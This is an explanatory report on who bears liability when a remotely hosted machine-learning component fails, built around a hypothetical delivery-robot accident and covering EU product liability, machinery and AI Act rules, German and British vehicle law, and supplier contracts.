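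For the bus stop, it is better to use integrity levels for some parts of the system and an assurance case for the detector. Integrity levels suit the link, the server hardware, the timeout, the speed limit beside the bus and the brakes, because engineers can write down requirements for them. The learned detector needs an assurance case with a numerical target for missed pedestrians in each condition, because without a number "acceptably safe" can mean whatever the evidence supports. That target can be modest if the car only ever uses the detector to slow down. If the car uses it to drive past the bus at 50, the case would need something like the 30 million hours, or an argument strong enough to replace them, and no standard yet describes such an argument.

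## Who answers for a failure: liability and operator rules in Europe

Committees have not settled how to show that a remote learned component is safe enough, but when one injures someone, a court has to decide who pays. In Europe, that decision depends on product liability law, safety rules for machines and vehicles, and contracts the injured person has never seen. A hypothetical accident can show how these fit together.

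In March 2027, a robot maker sells 30 small delivery robots to a fleet operator, which uses them in a shopping district in an EU country. Each robot sends camera images over 5G to an edge server, where a machine-learning model classifies the way ahead as clear or not. A separate company, the model provider, trained the model. The network operator carries the data and hosts the model on a server that also runs its radio software. A property company owns the district.

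On a market day in October, the crowd overloads the radio cell and the server. Answers still reach the robots at the usual rate, but each is based on the street as it was 1.5 seconds earlier. When a shopper steps out of a doorway, a robot travelling at 6 kilometres an hour receives the answer "clear", covers 2.5 metres on outdated information and knocks her down. Its only on-board protection, a bumper switch, stops it after the impact. She breaks her hip, and her losses come to €200,000.

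All five companies contributed to the failure. The maker's watchdog timed the gap between answers but did not check the age of the images they were based on. The model provider had released a slower version the week before. The network operator gave radio traffic priority over the model. The fleet operator sent out all 30 robots after telling the network operator to expect 20. The site owner approved the market without warning anyone about the crowd.

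### Whom the shopper can sue

The injured person's strongest claim comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). The injured person must prove the injury, a defect in a product, and a causal link between the two, but does not have to show that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

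Software counts as a product, even if the customer only reaches it through a cloud service, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The robot maker is liable for the robot and for every component within its control, including any "related service", which is a connected digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. One of the directive's examples is live traffic data for a navigation system. The hosted model fits the definition because the robots cannot find their way without its answers.

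A service is within the maker's control if the maker supplies it, or authorises or consents to someone else supplying it. Here the maker chose the model and built the robot around it, so the maker answers for the model much as it would for a brake bought from a supplier. The result could differ if the fleet operator had connected another model through an open interface, because a maker does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending a brand. The shopper could then claim against the supplier of the new model if that model was defective. She could also claim against the fleet operator if the swap was a "substantial modification" that increased the risk, because whoever makes such a change and puts the product back into service is liable as its manufacturer.

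Makers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from a related service or an update within their control. The robot maker therefore cannot use this defence, even though the slower model arrived seven months after the sale.

| Party | Liability without fault under the directive | Main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Yes, for the robot and the hosted model | Hardly any on these facts |
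| Model provider | Yes, if its model was defective and made the robot defective | Proving that the defect lies in the robot's design |
| Network operator, as host | Probably, on the same terms | The same |
| Network operator, as carrier | No, for internet access | Not needed |
| Fleet operator | Only if it modified the robots or presented itself as their maker | National law on negligence applies instead |
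| Site owner | No | National law on negligence applies instead |

The model provider has a good defence, because its model classified each image correctly and the robot would have stopped if it had checked the age of the answers. The fleet operator's branding matters, because a company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its name on it is liable as the maker. A delivery firm's logo on the side of the robot probably does not go that far, but selling the robot under the firm's own brand would.

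### A lost connection and a late answer

Recital 17 is one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles and guide courts in reading them. Under this recital, internet access is not a related service, because the European Parliament and Council considered it unreasonable to make manufacturers liable for faults in something they cannot control. But a product that depends on internet access may still be defective, and its manufacturer liable, if it "fails to maintain safety" when the connection is lost.

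The recital covers a loss of connectivity, but the shopper's robot never lost its connection. A court might treat answers that arrive too late to be useful as a loss of connectivity. Even if it did not, a robot that cannot tell an old answer from a new one arguably fails the general test of safety. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some member states may restrict this defence. The maker would struggle to make that case, because engineers have long known how to reject old messages.

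The network operator's roles as internet provider and AI host need separate treatment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018), the EU's telecoms code, includes internet access in its definition of electronic communications services. Running a customer's AI model is different from carrying signals, so the exclusion probably does not protect the operator as a host.

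A private connection is harder to classify. If the robots' data go no further than a server inside the operator's own network, they may never touch the internet, and the maker may have paid for a guaranteed delay. The recital's reason, lack of control, is then much weaker. ERA's *Related service*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition of a related service in the Data Act, an EU law on data from connected devices. That definition excludes all electronic communications services, whereas recital 17 mentions only internet access. A claimant could therefore argue that a private 5G link sold together with the model belongs to the related service. No court has yet had the chance to decide this.

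The boundary may become harder to draw. A text on the proposed Digital Networks Act, published by the Council of the EU, describes cloud and edge computing as becoming an integral part of connectivity infrastructure. The operators in the stadium trial present their business the same way.

### Proving what happened

The shopper saw a robot hit her but knows nothing about queues on a server. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. Machine learning is one of the directive's examples of such complexity, and she does not have to explain how the model works. The company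 may try to rebut each presumption.

The directive's disclosure rule applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties. If an injured person sues only the robot maker, and the record of the delay is on the network operator's server, she depends on national procedure to get it. The maker has the same difficulty, since it needs that record to recover money from the operator.

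If several companies are liable for the same injury, she can collect the full €200,000 from any of them, and they then settle their shares under national law. No contract or statutory ceiling may reduce what they owe her. Her compensation may be cut if she was at fault, but not because an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness, contributed to the accident.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the robot had broken a shop's display cabinet, the shop would have to rely on other law, as would a factory that lost a week's production because a remote model stopped responding.

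### When the new rules start

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Austria looks likely to miss the date. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November but parliament had not received a government bill. It is unclear how many other states will be late.

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so injured people can miss out on some of its protection if a member state is late in implementing it. Until Austria implements the new directive, its courts would have to interpret the old law in line with it as far as possible. An injured person who still received less than the directive provides for might be able to claim the difference from the state.

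A robot placed on the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures somebody in 2030. Lawyers disputed whether software supplied over a network counted as a product under those rules. A fleet with robots placed on the market before and after the rules change will fall under two liability regimes.

### The machine has to be safe when the link fluctuates

A pavement robot is too slow to count as a motor vehicle under EU type-approval law, so it falls under the rules for machinery. The European Parliament and Council's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies directly in every member state from 20 January 2027. The provisions below are from the text before an amendment in July 2026.

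The rule on lost communication is stricter than recital 17. An interruption of the network connection, its return or its "fluctuation in whatever manner" must not lead to a hazardous situation. Delays that grow with the crowd are a fluctuation, so the rule closely fits the market-day accident. It also strengthens the shopper's claim, because the court presumes that the robot was defective if she shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

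Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, and some need both. Their control system must perform its safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor gives orders. If the maker argues that the control system includes the edge server to meet this requirement, the rule on fluctuating connections applies to the link between the robot and the server. A robot whose only onboard safety device is a bumper can hardly comply with both rules.

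Remote supervision means supervision by a person, not by an AI model. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movement and working area. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This could repeat the Wuhan problem on a small scale. Suppose the link fails while a robot is halfway across a street. The supervision rule requires the robot to stop operating, while the other rule requires that the interruption not create a hazard. The sensible design is for the robot to finish crossing using its on-board sensors and stop on the far kerb. The regulation does not specify whether that movement counts as operating, so a maker would do well to settle this with the authorities before selling the robot.

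Makers of most machinery can declare for themselves that it complies, but an outside body must assess any learned safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that phrase. It clearly covers a model that keeps learning while in use, but may not cover one that stays fixed between releases, even though each new release can behave differently.

Remote hosting also makes it unclear whether the list applies. One entry covers learned safety components sold separately, and another covers machines with such systems "embedded" in them. A maker that trains its own detector and runs it on an edge server has not sold it separately or embedded it in the ordinary sense of the word. The purpose of the list suggests that the detector should still need an outside assessment, but the maker could argue otherwise.

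The record-keeping duties also suit software inside the machine. The machine must identify its installed safety-relevant software, collect evidence of changes to it, and keep a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years. These duties don't clearly apply when a model provider changes a file on a remote server, so the maker could meet them all and still not know which model the robot was using on a given day.

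### What the AI Act adds after the 2026 changes

The main duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A model can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs outside assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components for managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water or energy supplies.

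The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the first route. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the AI Act's duties reach a product only through that product's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, that applying the AI Act and machinery law together might lead to overlaps. Motor vehicles were already in Section B.

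The delivery robot's model may therefore be classed as high-risk, but its maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight. Ståhl and Romani, two European trade union officials, point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that the Commission has until August 2028 to add such safeguards to the machinery rules.

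| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national product liability laws |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in Annex I products |

The two AI Act dates come from AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator.

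The Act's high-risk rules might cover the bus-stop detector from the previous section, even though they do not cover the robot, if the detector counts as a safety component in managing road traffic. Article 25 would then require the detector's provider and the companies that supply it with models, tools or services to have a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. For a detector that runs on rented computers, this could include test results and notice of changes. The Act gives the robot maker no right to such an agreement, so the maker has to negotiate one. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to any company that builds on those models, but a model that only detects obstacles is not general-purpose.

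The definition of "safety component" will determine how many remote models these duties cover. A European Parliament summary describes a definition limited to AI systems likely to have a negative impact. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing it further could exclude AI-supported braking. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a worker and never brakes, and the forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. This lack of evidence is a practical drawback of the delay. The machinery rules require self-evolving safety systems to keep data on their decisions for a year, so the worst case is a fixed model that does not count as self-evolving.

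### If the robot were a van

The law also governs who may put a vehicle on a public road. Germany has separate rules for vehicles that a person drives remotely and vehicles that drive themselves.

The remote-driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a summary by the law firm CMS. It covers vehicles driven by a person at a control station. Each vehicle needs an operating permit from the KBA, the authority that approved the Stuttgart garage. The ordinance uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance, in metres, that a vehicle travels without control because of data delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, a delay of 200 milliseconds amounts to 2.8 metres. The robot in the shopping district travelled a similar distance, 2.5 metres, during its delay, but nobody was measuring it.

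The ordinance also defines the minimal risk condition as more than a stop. The vehicle must come to a standstill in the safest possible place, with due regard to the traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. It can start this manoeuvre itself, and must do so if it loses the link to the driver. Stopping in the fast lane of a ring road would be hard to defend under this definition if an exit was within reach.

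The German Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a self-driving van to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If its radio link breaks, the vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition and may not simply complete its trip. The Chinese draft had a different emphasis, requiring a reasonable strategy that used local systems.

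Neither Germany's remote-driving ordinance nor its law on self-driving vehicles was written for a learned model that steers a vehicle from a server. The ordinance was written for human drivers. The law on self-driving vehicles fits better because the KBA used it to approve the Stuttgart garage, where equipment in the building does most of the driving. That approval covers only a closed site at walking speed.

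In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. Before the vehicle may drive itself on the road, the government must authorise it and name this company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is typically the maker or the software developer. The company must keep the vehicle able to drive safely and legally. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator, which may be the same company, must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

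The Act sets no time limit or manoeuvre for a vehicle that loses its network link. It leaves such details to authorisation requirements and operator licensing rules, and the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The Act's wording could also cause trouble for remote AI, because a vehicle drives itself only if "equipment of the vehicle" controls it, and a model on a network operator's server does not obviously fit that phrase. A developer planning such a vehicle would need to resolve this first.

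Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim of an accident first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to choose which company to claim against. Someone injured by a pavement robot that is not a self-driving vehicle under these Acts would not have this protection.

### What the contracts have to settle

Public law decides what compensation the shopper receives, but it does much less to settle how the companies share the cost or whether the robot maker can find out what happened. Contract terms written for ordinary cloud customers are poorly suited to settling either question.

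The first contract terms to settle are the service levels. If the contract promises that the hosted model will be available 99.9% of the time each month, it allows 43 minutes of downtime. The late answers on market day lasted 20 minutes, so the operator would have kept that promise even if all 20 minutes counted as downtime. They probably did not count, because the server was still answering. The maker needs a limit on the age of each answer, measured from when the camera image was taken, and on how many answers in a row may exceed it. It also needs the operator to refuse a 21st robot when there is capacity for only 20.

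Many providers cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. If the robot maker pays €3,000 a month for hosting, the cap is €36,000. The table covers the case where the shopper collected all €200,000 from the robot maker and a court then set the shares in the second column.

| Party | Share set by the court | Paid with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | €100,000 | €124,000 |
| Network operator | €60,000 | €36,000 |
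| Fleet operator | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Model provider | €0 | €0 |

The cap cannot reduce the shopper's compensation, but it moves €24,000 of the cost from the network operator to the maker. The directive leaves such caps largely to national law. It expressly allows a maker to give up its claim against a supplier of defective software if that supplier is a micro or small enterprise. A lawyer could argue that large suppliers may not have the same protection, but the text does not forbid giving it to them. A robot maker should ask for a separate, higher cap for injuries and check that the operator's insurance covers them.

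Access to logs may matter more than the cap. To show why the answers were old, the maker needs logs of when each image was taken, when it reached the server, how long it waited, which model version processed it and when the answer left. The machines' clocks must also agree, or the difference between them could hide a delay of 1.5 seconds.

The records must also be kept long enough for the shopper to use them if she sues. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Machinery law requires data on a self-evolving system's decisions to be kept for only one year, which may be over by the time she sues. It also requires the data only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority, so she may not be able to use them. A contract requiring the server's logs to be kept for at least three years after any reported accident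 would close this gap.

The fleet operator could use the Data Act to obtain the robot's own records. As Global Trade Alert summarises it, the Act requires providers of connected devices to make the devices' data accessible, and is meant to prevent unbalanced terms in data-sharing contracts. But radio records come from an electronic communications service, which the Act's definition of a related service excludes.

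Incidents have to be reported on two timescales. When the server falls behind, the robots need an automatic warning within a fraction of a second so that they can slow down. The companies need to tell each other about injuries and near misses within hours, because the same robots may be running in many other towns. This includes the model provider, even if its only contract is with the host. If one customer tells it of a serious error, it needs to warn the others that day.

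### One accountable party or several

There is a strong case for holding a single party accountable for this accident. The robot maker could have prevented it by having the robot check the age of each answer, whatever the other four companies did. Making the maker liable puts the cost on the company with the cheapest remedy and lets the shopper bring her claim against one company. Having a single accountable party also helps before any accident, because a regulator can require that company to hold the whole safety case. Britain's self-driving entity is based on the same reasoning.

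The argument is weaker if the answer is wrong rather than late. Suppose the model classified the pavement as empty, although the image was fresh and clearly showed the shopper. A robot that relies on the server to recognise people cannot detect that error. Only the model provider could have made such errors rarer, and it would have less reason to do so if only the robot maker paid. The maker could pass the cost on by contract, but a start-up that buys hosting from a national mobile operator usually has to accept the operator's terms, including the liability cap.

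Shared liability also protects the shopper if the robot maker goes bankrupt, since she can still claim from a solvent company that supplied a defective part. However, each company may expect another to carry out a check, and all of them pay lawyers to argue over what percentage each owes. Five insurers may also each charge for the same risk.

The EU's product liability directive combines single and shared responsibility reasonably well. The manufacturer is liable to the consumer for everything within its control, and companies that supplied defective parts are liable alongside it. For remote AI, it would probably be better to keep this arrangement and also require one company to hold the safety case and the others to supply evidence for it. Article 25 of the AI Act is a model for this requirement, but it does not apply to machinery.

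The rules are still weakest for the fleet operator, which overloaded the server. The shopper would have to prove its negligence under national law, without the help of the directive's presumptions. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have eased such claims, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of AI suppliers. The proposal's revival is uncertain because the centrist groups that support the Commission's president disagree about it, as *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October.
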